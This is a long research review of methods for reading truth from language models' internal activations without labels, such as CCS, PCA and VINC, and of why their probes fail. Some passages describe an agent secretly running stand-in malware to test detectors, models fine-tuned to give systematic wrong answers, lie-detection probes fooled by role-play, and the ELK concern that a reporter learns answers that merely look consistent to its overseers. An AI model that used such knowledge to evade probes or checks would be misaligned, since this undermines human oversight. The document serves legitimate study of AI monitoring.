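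Canavan and colleagues also tried to reduce the influence of strong features by rescaling the scores of every direction in the ensembles to the same variance. This worsened performance with the agreement cue. High variance is evidently a somewhat useful sign that a feature matters, even though the feature with the most variance may be the wrong one.

### Training sets with few counterexamples

A balanced dataset is unlikely in some of the situations where a label-free method would be most useful. Someone looking for harmful code, for example, will usually have many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. The formula 4a²p(1 − p) predicts that this imbalance will seriously weaken the truth signal, regardless of which class is missing.

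Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. This is surprising because, when every solution is incorrect, the texts that call the solution true are all false and the rest are all true. Subtracting each group's average should then remove truth along with the answer word.

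The asymmetry may arise because the model misclassifies many incorrect solutions as correct but few correct ones as incorrect. Suppose it misclassifies 30% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. With a strength of 2, the variance of the model's truth judgments would be 3.4 in the all-incorrect set and 0.8 in the all-correct set, so the all-incorrect set would still contain a strong signal. One could check this by testing whether the effect disappears on problems where the model identifies nearly all incorrect solutions.

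The results for harmful code were worse. Each example was a sequence of ten shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. An AI agent, GPT-4o mini, wrote most of the sequences while either doing its assigned task or secretly trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The training sets contained 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences. The researchers measured how often a method gave a randomly chosen safe sequence a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

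When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method exceeded 75% on either Llama 3.1 8B or 70B. The only method that exceeded 75% was a probe trained on labeled number comparisons instead of the unbalanced set. It reached 87% on the 70B model but only 67% on the 8B model, where CCS trained on balanced data could reach 75%.

Imbalance is only part of the problem here. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the same work, reports that label-free methods did poorly even on the balanced shell data. The paper attributes this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so length was a distractor that did little to distinguish them.

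The shell data also contain a possible shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore do better than chance by detecting the weaker model's style, without recognizing anything harmful, which makes the low scores look even worse.

Using a rough classifier, such as the model's direct answers, to balance the training set doesn't help much when one class is very rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are malicious and the classifier is right 80% of the time on both classes. It flags 80 malicious examples and 1,980 safe ones. Drawing half of a new training set from the flagged examples and half from the others raises the malicious share only from 1% to about 2%. By the variance formula, the truth signal rises from 0.16 to 0.32, compared with 4 in a balanced set. Canavan and colleagues mention balancing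 the set this way but warn that the other problems could affect the classifier too.

### Size and further training

The largest models in these experiments have 70 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The results don't show a simple trend with size. Laurito and colleagues, who mostly used models with around 7 billion parameters, generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had found in Chinchilla. In one of their experiments, the prompt only implied a character's opinion, and their CCS probes never followed it. They think this is most likely because a smaller model does not represent such an opinion clearly enough to distract a probe.

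By that reasoning, a more capable model could be more vulnerable, because it represents more features that might compete with truth. But it should also encode the correct answer more often, which would strengthen the truth signal. For example, the probe trained on number comparisons detected malicious commands much better in the 70B model than in the 8B model. Instruction tuning may also help, as the results for T5-FLAN-XXL suggest, though that is only one model from an old family.

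Whether surface features win over truth in a new model depends on the ratio between the strength of truth and the strength of the distractors on the dataset. A researcher can measure this ratio with labeled examples, by comparing how much the pair differences vary with the correct answer and with each suspected distractor. This won't reveal distractors that nobody has thought of, and the ratio may be different on questions too hard to label.

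## Is truth what stays the same when the wording changes?

Rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true. So a researcher can write each statement in several ways and require a probe to score every version alike, which should stop the probe from relying on punctuation, word order or stray words such as "Banana". Researchers have used the same idea in image recognition for years, because a cropped photograph of a horse still shows a horse. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) works out what such training can recover.

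### All of the content, but only as a block

They treat each example x as the output of an unknown function f, which combines some hidden quantities c, the content, with others s, the style. Altering the example keeps the content and changes some of the style:

x = f(c, s)

x̃ = f(c, s̃)

A network g receives pairs of x and x̃, and training minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the network's outputs for the two versions. The second is the entropy of the outputs, which is high when they are spread out evenly. Subtracting it stops the network from giving every example the same output. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any smooth network that minimises this quantity has the output

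g(x) = h(c)

for some invertible function h. We could therefore calculate the content from the output, and the output depends on nothing else. They call this "block-identifiability".

The proof requires that the function f be smooth and invertible, that the alterations never change the content, and that every style variable have some chance of changing. The network must also have exactly as many outputs as the content has dimensions. Content and style may be correlated. All the hidden quantities must vary continuously, however, so the theorem applies to a yes-or-no property like truth only by analogy.

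The weakness for our purpose is the function h. Suppose the content consists of truth t and popular belief b. The network might output t and b, but it might equally output t + b and t − b. Neither of these last two numbers is truth. We could calculate truth by combining them, but we could not learn how from any number of altered examples.

Counting gives the same result for yes-or-no features. If t and b are each +1 or −1, 16 rules assign a yes-or-no answer to each combination. Paraphrasing changes neither t nor b, so all 16 rules give the same answer before and after. Paraphrases therefore rule out none of the seven ways to split four clusters in two.

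In practice, the content of a statement includes much more than truth and belief. Paraphrasing a statement also preserves its topic and political leaning. A probe has only one output, and it could satisfy the invariance condition perfectly if that output depended only on the topic.

An experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues with computer-generated images of seven kinds of object illustrates this. When they only distorted the colours, the network's outputs kept the object's position but predicted its kind poorly, with a score of 0.42 out of 1. When they only took large crops, the outputs kept the colours, and the score was 0.28. With both alterations, it was 0.97. The network reliably learned the kind of object only when the alterations also disrupted the easier features. For truth, this would require an alteration that changes what people believe about a statement but not whether it is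 true, and rewording can't do that.

### Five ways to change a statement

Some changes exclude more than paraphrasing does:

| Change | Truth | Popular belief | What the change can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same | Same | Choice and order of words |
| New prompt template | Same | Same | Layout and instructions |
| Translation | Same | Mostly the same | Vocabulary and spelling |
| Negation | Reverses | Reverses | Topic, and words that merely go together |
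| New topic | May differ | May differ | Directions that work for one topic only |

Negation is the most useful of these. A rule based on t and b must reverse its answer whenever both t and b reverse, and only four of the 16 rules do so: truth, belief, and each of these with the labels swapped. This reduces the seven possible splits to two. For example, it excludes the rule "true and widely believed", because "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false and its negation is not widely believed, so both fail the test. But negation can't distinguish truth from belief, and any other opinion that reverses with the statement, such as a political party's view, adds more candidates.

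Translation might separate truth from belief a little, since speakers of different languages don't share all their misconceptions. This would work only if the model's record of what people believe depended on the language of the statement.

Changing the prompt template can change more than the wording. In an experiment on TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free methods are sensitive to details of the prompt that should not matter, and they see no principled reason to choose one template over another. The "professor" prompt that made PCA more accurate on Mistral-7B mentions a careful expert, which may make correctness more salient to the model than popular belief. Farquhar and colleagues also tried training on several templates at once, but did not find that it systematically helped.

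Unlike a new wording, a new topic gives us a different statement with its own truth value, so there is no pair of scores to compare. Instead, the direction should stay the same across topics, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about chemistry.

### VINC: paraphrase and negation in one objective

EleutherAI, a research group, combined two of these changes in a method called VINC, which stands for variance, invariance and negative covariance. The work began in 2023 as an attempt to make CCS more robust. VINC needs several paraphrases of each statement and several of its negation. It looks for the direction that maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

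- Variance: how much the scores differ from one statement to another, after averaging over the paraphrases of each statement. The term adds the same quantity for the negations.
- Invariance: minus the variance of the scores among paraphrases of the same statement, again with the same quantity for the negations.
- Negative covariance: minus twice the covariance between a statement's average score and that of its negation, as in the formula for PCA on contrast pairs.

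A version called VINC-S adds a supervision term, which favors directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one in a small labeled set.

All of these terms are quadratic in the probe's weights, so VINC has an exact solution, which is the leading eigenvector of a matrix, as in PCA. Unlike CCS, VINC doesn't depend on random starting weights. However, reversing the direction doesn't change any of the terms, so EleutherAI still used labeled examples to decide which end was "true".

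A small example shows what the objective favors. Take four balanced features, each with its own direction and no noise, and give the first three terms equal weight. A strength of 2 means that the feature adds +2 or −2 to the score. The topic has the same value for a statement and its negation, while the wording varies among paraphrases and averages out:

| Feature | Strength | Variance | Invariance | Negative covariance | Total |
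|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Popular belief | 3 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Topic | 4 | 32 | 0 | −32 | 0 |
| Wording | 5 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

Ordinary PCA on the separate texts would find wording, the strongest feature. VINC excludes wording and topic, but it still finds the strongest remaining feature, which is belief rather than truth.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 tasks, using models fine-tuned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder questions with "Bob". The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S reached 0.648 with its best settings and a uniform prompt layout. A probe based only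 on the difference between the averages of the two labeled classes reached 0.63, and one that used variance and negation but no paraphrases reached 0.611.

EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful and says that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". Across all layers, the negation term hurt performance. The test may have been unfair to the method, because the probes read activations at the answer, while fine-tuning had affected the models' behavior at the end of the prompt. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that adding paraphrases would help much.

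### Why probes fail on negated statements

The early supervised probe that did badly on negated sentences had learned only from affirmative ones. Levinstein and Herrmann, who ran that test, concluded that it had found something that goes with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) identify what that something might be. They approximate the activation of each statement by

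activation ≈ m + t·G + t·p·P

Here m is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. G is a general truth direction. P is a second direction that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

The product t·p identifies the same statements as the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suggested. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so t·p is +1, and Paris and France are closely associated.

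If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always 1, and true and false statements differ by 2(G + P). Nothing in the data separates G from P. Now suppose that a probe uses the direction G + P on negated statements. These differ by 2(G − P), so the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is

2(G + P)·(G − P) = 2(|G|² − |P|²)

The probe ranks the negated statements mostly correctly if G is longer than P and mostly backwards if P is longer. If G and P are equally long, the probe performs at chance.

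Bürger and colleagues fitted G and P to labeled statements on six topics, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The general direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. They found a similar pair of directions in several other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal another important direction. When they removed both directions, a new direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics. Models therefore also have features that correlate with truth within a single topic.

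Pairing statements with their negations can remove P without labels. A statement contributes t·G + t·P. Its negation has the opposite truth value and the opposite p, so it contributes −t·G + t·P. Subtracting the negation's contribution from the statement's leaves 2t·G. If the formula is accurate, a label-free method that uses these differences can't pick up association instead of truth. CCS, trained on such pairs, averaged 84.8% on topics left out of training, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. Logistic regression with labels reached 94.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

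Pairing matters because truth accounts for little of the variance in the raw activations. The two leading truth-related directions explain only about 10% of it.

As with Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, these results can't show whether G is truth or popular belief. Bürger and colleagues describe five of their six datasets as uncontroversial, so the formula would fit about as well with b in place of t.

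*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests whether failures on negated statements come from the probe or the model. It trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic, then tested them on the negated versions. The probes passed this test on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models, so the model seems to matter more.

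A pass only required an AUROC above 0.5. In the formula, this means roughly that G is longer than P, so a pass doesn't show that the probe is accurate on negated statements. The low threshold may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B passed on some topics, although Bürger and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in the closely related Llama-3-8B. The two directions may be about equally strong in these models, with the stronger one varying by topic.

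In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements also worked on statements joined by "and" and by "or". On three topics, they did better with "and" than with "or". The joined statements contained only facts from the training data, so this tests whether the model combines truth values, not whether the probes work for new facts.

### Rewording and translation

Paraphrasing a question can change a model's answer. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Apparently, a paraphrase that preserves a statement's truth can still change whether such a model judges it true. A probe that followed the model's judgment perfectly would therefore violate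 the invariance condition on some questions.

Popular misconceptions can be more stable. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that when GPT-3 was asked what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff, it answered that the others would follow, and it repeated the myth when the question was reworded. Models' scores on paraphrased questions also closely matched their scores on the originals. These results concern answers rather than activations, but they show that a model can give the same wrong answer across paraphrases.

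*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. An "honesty direction" in their activations had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of TruthfulQA question but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases.

However, the wording may not be the main cause of the drop. The paraphrases came from a separate set of 106 questions, so the new questions may explain some of it. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.587 after replacing individual words, 0.593 after restructuring the sentence and 0.579 after translating it into another language and back. If the direction depended on particular wordings, we might expect small changes to lower the AUROC less than large ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers may also have created a feature unlike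 the one that ordinary models use for truth.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the probe's weaknesses from the model's. They altered statements and trained a new probe on each altered version, so that a low score would mean the information had become harder to read, not just that it had moved to another direction. The alterations were typos, extra punctuation, word order in the style of the film character Yoda, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. The study covered ten models and four datasets.

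In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes and direct questioning both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true-or-false statements before the wording changed. The probes' scores fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable to the model. Negation had no effect on a retrained non-linear probe, which is consistent with the model representing the truth of negated statements in a partly different direction. Translation lowered the scores the most relative to how predictable the text remained.

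Brittle knowledge, the conclusion in the paper's title, is only one possible explanation. In this example, the model's own true-or-false judgments deteriorated faster than the probes' scores, so the model may have understood the altered sentences less well. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline on questions the model could answer correctly, but they selected those questions by its answers to the original benchmark, and it may no longer have known the answers after the alteration. They acknowledge that their changes are often artificial, and they did not test natural paraphrases.

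The results for translation conflict with those of Bürger and colleagues, whose English-trained classifier was only a few percentage points less accurate on German statements. They used a very similar model, and their test was harder in one respect because they didn't retrain the classifier in German. But they translated only the first 50 statements of each dataset, and a native speaker checked the translations, whereas Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation. Translation errors can change whether a statement is true, so they may explain part of the difference. The languages and the selection of statements may also contribute.

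### From one task to another

The evidence is less favorable when the task changes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They mainly studied Qwen 2.5 7B, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those datasets and the ones on biology or mathematics.

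They then compared the probes' directions and found that the cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, but above 0.7 for two general-knowledge datasets where transfer worked well. Across all pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so it explained about a third of the variation. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarities in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No two directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most similarities were below 0.17 in absolute value.

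Many of these cosines are too large for the directions to be called orthogonal. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.017, so a value of 0.3 is far above chance. But the shared part could be the model's confidence or the length of its answer rather than truth. Low cosines also don't prove that two probes disagree, since the orthogonal probes in Roger's toy case gave identical answers. The failures of transfer are therefore better evidence than the cosines.

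If the directions do share something, we can estimate how much training on more tasks could help. Suppose each task's direction is the sum of a common part and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between two tasks' directions is then the common part's share of the squared length. If this share is 0.3, the average of six tasks' directions has a cosine of 0.46 with the direction for a seventh. With an unlimited number of tasks, the cosine would rise only to √0.3, or about 0.55.

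Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, and more complex probes did no better. On average, the six-task probe accepted 34% of incorrect answers and 52% of correct ones. A stricter threshold reduced these figures to 9% and 24%.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports much better transfer from simple statements to question answering. The type of question may explain some of the disagreement, because one of its two tests used general-knowledge questions, and Azizian and colleagues also found transfer on those. A wrong answer to a mathematical word problem may come from a calculation error, and a model may represent that differently from a false claim about a city. The paper's probes were also trained on several topics and on negated statements, which should make them rely less on features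 specific to one topic.

### Do larger models have a more stable truth direction?

The tests on negated statements suggest that they do, since the number of topics passed rose from none to six between the smallest and largest Llama models. Those models differ in more than size, though. Llama-3.1-8B passed on four topics and Llama-2-7B on none, although they are almost the same size, so better training may matter as much.

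Haller and colleagues found the opposite for altered text. When they measured how steeply a non-linear probe's scores fell as the text became less predictable, Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust of their models and Gemma-3 4B the most robust. The largest Llama model also has the largest activations, which make it easier for a new probe to overfit its training statements. The models' own true-or-false judgments support this explanation, because they involve no trained probe and became slightly more robust with size.

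*Correctness Is a Direction* also found that the directions for different tasks did not become more alike as models got larger. They were most clearly separate in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the largest models tested, where no cosine between them exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. A larger model may represent truth more consistently across a statement and its negation while still using different features to judge biology questions and common misconceptions.

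## Can truth be told apart from what people believe?

Rewording or negating a statement affects truth and popular belief in the same way, so neither change can separate them. Even perfectly labeled examples may not be enough, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain with an imaginary security system in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. To do this well, it has to model what will happen in the vault, including events the camera misses. If a thief is going to put a fake picture in front of the camera and take the diamond, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the video. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions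 such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

People can label only cases where they can tell what happened, and two different reporters answer all of these correctly. The "direct translator" finds the diamond's location in the predictor's model of the vault and puts it into words. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. If the thief uses a fake picture that nobody could detect, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". The training data contain no correctly labeled cases of this kind, so the two reporters have identical loss. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce.

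On every question that people can answer, a probe for truth gives the same answer as a probe for what a well-informed person would conclude. A label-free method doesn't copy anyone's labels, but to tell the two apart it still needs a condition that truth meets and that person's conclusions do not.

### A consistent believer meets the same conditions

A medieval astronomer could hold beliefs that are partly mistaken but fully consistent. If a language model represents which statements he would accept, a probe for his opinions can have a CCS loss of zero, because he accepts "The Sun moves around the Earth" and rejects its negation. Paraphrasing the statement doesn't change whether he accepts it, so the probe also passes tests of invariance.

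If the model strongly represents a person's opinions, the statements he accepts will also form one cluster and those he rejects another. The gap between these clusters may be even clearer than the gap between true and false statements, because a dogmatic person is certain about questions on which the model is unsure.

Finally, his opinions can make separate views agree, just as a shared belief produced the same agreement rates as truth in the earlier calculation.

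*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) treats training text as the work of many agents, each with their own beliefs and desires, who write to achieve something. A model that can infer an author's beliefs from the first paragraph will be better at predicting the second, so training should favor representing those beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues give political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions as examples of agents whose beliefs a model might represent. In a set of politicians' claims, label-free methods have found political leaning instead of factual correctness.

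### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether label-free methods would follow one person's opinion. They used film reviews again, but instead of a random word they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random regardless of the review. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and it ended with the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

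With Chinchilla, the label-free methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Unlike with "Banana" and "Shed", the CCS runs did not split into two groups. A PCA plot showed a large division by Alice's opinion and, within each half, a smaller one by sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL gave similar results, but they were as clear only when Alice stated her opinion several times.

However, these probes may not have tracked an opinion. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the answer "positive" repeats a word from her sentence and the answer "negative" doesn't. A probe that only detects whether the two words match would give the same results, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The probes could also be tracking likely text, since everyone in the prompt copies Alice and her opinion is therefore what the speaker is most likely to say next.

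A second experiment avoids the repeated word. It uses DBpedia, a collection of texts on fourteen topics, such as companies, animals and films. The model reads several examples in which Alice chooses between two topics for a text. In the modified version, she answers correctly except when the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt then presents a new text that Alice has not yet classified.

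Half of the new texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which side of each probe meant "correct", so that a probe that followed Alice on companies would be scored as wrong there. Almost half of the CCS probes did follow her. These probes were accurate on the other topics and differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights.

PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer for companies. But the activations formed four clusters, and a boundary could split them by either the correct topic or Alice's answer, so these methods may have succeeded on this dataset by chance.

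This experiment doesn't show what the probes tracked either, because the worked examples also lead the model to predict wrong answers about companies. Whether a probe follows Alice's beliefs or her likely answer, it will be wrong whenever she is, so the distinction matters little for finding truth, but it does affect how to fix the problem. A different prompt might help if the probe follows likely text, but perhaps not if the model represents many people's beliefs regardless of the prompt.

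### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report some more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets. As in EleutherAI's test of VINC-S, the models learned to answer correctly for "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes for "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. To decide whether one sentence implies another, he checks whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never".

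A probe trained on prompts with "Alice" could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two coincide there. Prompts with "Bob" separate them. Mallen and colleagues measured success as a share of the gap between a bad probe and a good one:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers to prompts containing "Bob". The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers to prompts containing "Alice". Both are measured against the correct answers.

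The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap when it was trained with "Alice" and tested with "Bob". In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. Logistic regression on contrast pairs reached 0.79, recovering 75% of this gap. Four other supervised probes recovered between 60% and 72%. CCS and PCA, which used labels only to decide which side was "true", each recovered 54%.

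Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer for Bob, while those on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe performed close to its best on the kind of questions it was trained on.

CCS and PCA did much worse when trained on all the available questions, which is how label-free methods are meant to be used. CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%. The larger training set added both Bob's prompts and harder questions, so we can't tell which of these caused the decline. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, mixing at least ten prompt templates reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 67% to −1%, whereas logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

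Truth may not have been the only stable feature in these models. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not switch to tracking the model's output when Mallen and colleagues tested them on prompts with "Alice". This suggests the activations also contain Bob's answer when the prompt doesn't mention him. Some of his rules depend on simple features, such as the presence of "not", so a model might well represent them in every prompt.

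The same probes can also flag unusual inputs without identifying the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs on hard questions were by comparison. With supervised probes, this measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. But the AUROC was still between 0.73 and 0.90 on three datasets where the model's answers differed little between the two names, so the method may partly be detecting the name itself.

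Truth is easier to tell apart from belief in these models than it is for a widespread misconception. Fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever the prompt contained "Alice", and the models learned the artificial rules behind Bob's mistakes at the same time. A popular myth, by contrast, appears in many texts by many authors, often without a name or similar cue marking it as one person's opinion.

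### What a character hasn't seen

Stories about mistaken characters provide a more natural way to separate a fact from someone's belief about it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one about Noor, who works in a coffee shop. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. In one version of the story Noor sees this happen, and in the other she doesn't:

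| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk. | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk. | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk. | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk. | No | Yes |

In both versions, switching from almond to oat milk reverses the value in each of the last two columns. Treating each pair of statements as a contrast pair would therefore not help a label-free method distinguish between the columns.

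Zhu and colleagues used labels to train a separate linear probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads outside the first layers predicted what was true in the story. Most probes predicted what the character believed no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some individual heads carried enough information to distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief.

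They then changed these activations while the model answered questions about what the character believed. Without any change, the model was right in 95% of the stories where the character knew the facts but only 33% of those where the character was mistaken. Pushing the activations away from the direction for what was true raised accuracy to 49% when the character was mistaken and lowered it to 84% when the character knew the facts. Pushing them towards the direction for "the character believes it, but it is false" changed these figures to 66% and 85%. Pushing them along a random direction had almost no effect.

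So a 7-billion-parameter model can represent a fact and a character's mistake about it separately, and these representations affect its answers. Zhu and colleagues interpret the representation of what is true in the story as the model's own belief. But any attentive reader would reach the same conclusion about the milk, so the experiment can't distinguish the model's own belief from a simulation of a reader's.

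### Probes under role-play

The most thorough test of supervised probes under role-play dates from September 2026. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play fifteen characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered the same questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant, which produced 8,916 answers in total.

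In the first test, the probes scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. Most earlier probes ranked true answers above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second test, the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt.

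The table gives AUROCs for the new probe from this study and four of the earlier ones, all on Llama 3.3 70B. The last two columns are for separate tests in which the true answer contradicts what a character believes or breaks an instruction:

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth contradicts character's belief | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
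| True and false statements in the assistant's turn | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| The model's answer when asked whether it lied | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe: statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

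Several probes that do badly under role-play do well when truth contradicts only the character's belief. For example, the probe for whether the model lied scored 0.99 in that test but 0.33 in another test with the same character prompt. So treating the character's beliefs as true can't explain all of its role-play failures.

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that many probes respond partly to whether an answer follows instructions. A model told to play a flat-earther disobeys the prompt if it calls the Earth round. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies did worst in the instruction test but still scored 0.90 with the same character prompt. On Gemma 4, the probe for whether the model lied did almost perfectly when truth conflicted with instructions, with likely text or with a character's belief, but scored only 0.17 under role-play.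 The researchers conclude that other misleading features probably remain to be found.

Their own probe scored at least 0.90 under role-play on all three models. Its perfect score in the instruction test is unsurprising, since its training data included questions whose true answer broke an instruction. The role-play results are more impressive, because the probe was not trained on any of the characters.

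But these characters mostly hold beliefs that few people share today, and the test excludes questions that the assistant gets wrong, so a probe for what a modern, well-informed person thinks would get a perfect score. It would also get a perfect score on Bob's arithmetic and Noor's milk. These experiments separate truth from the opinion of a particular character, but not from the opinion of informed people. Telling Christiano and colleagues' two reporters apart requires the second distinction.

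### Would stricter logic exclude other believers?

Real people are less consistent than the imaginary astronomer. Someone may believe that natural remedies are harmless and also that some plants are poisonous. Groups can be inconsistent even if none of their members are, as a small example shows:

| | Is the drug effective? | Is it cheap? | Is it effective and cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
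| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's beliefs are consistent, but the majority accepts both parts of a claim and rejects the whole. A test on statements joined by "and" would therefore rule out a probe that followed majority opinion, but not a probe for truth. Further tests could use "or", "if" and chains of several statements, and each would exclude some groups whose majority opinions are inconsistent. This is a serious argument for richer constraints, because the alternatives to truth that a model trained on human text is most likely to represent are the beliefs of real groups.

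It works less well if the probe's output is graded. In the example, two thirds of the people consider the drug effective, two thirds consider it cheap, one third accept both claims, and everyone accepts at least one. These shares obey the usual rule of probability:

2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1

The same holds for any group whose members are each consistent, because an average of consistent sets of probabilities is also consistent. A probe that reported the share of such a group that believes each statement would therefore pass every logical test on probabilities. The CCS confidence loss would penalize this probe, for example by (1/3)² = 0.11 when two thirds of the group believe a statement. But it would also penalize a probe that accurately reported the model's own probabilities whenever the model was uncertain.

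Logic also can't show which of several consistent sets of beliefs is true. Twenty claims that don't imply anything about one another can be true or false in 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Adding compound statements doesn't rule out any of these combinations, because each combination already determines which compounds are true. Claims about the world are often connected by evidence, so someone who believes the Earth is flat has to explain time zones. That makes a false system of beliefs harder to maintain, but its defender can always reject one of the connecting claims.

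Christiano and colleagues considered a similar idea for their reporters. People could compare answers across many situations and penalize suspicious patterns, such as two nearly identical break-ins in which the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it. But a bad reporter, they argue, could learn to give whatever answers would look consistent to the people checking them. They suspect such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. In practice, we also choose between consistent stories by preferring simple explanations that have worked before.

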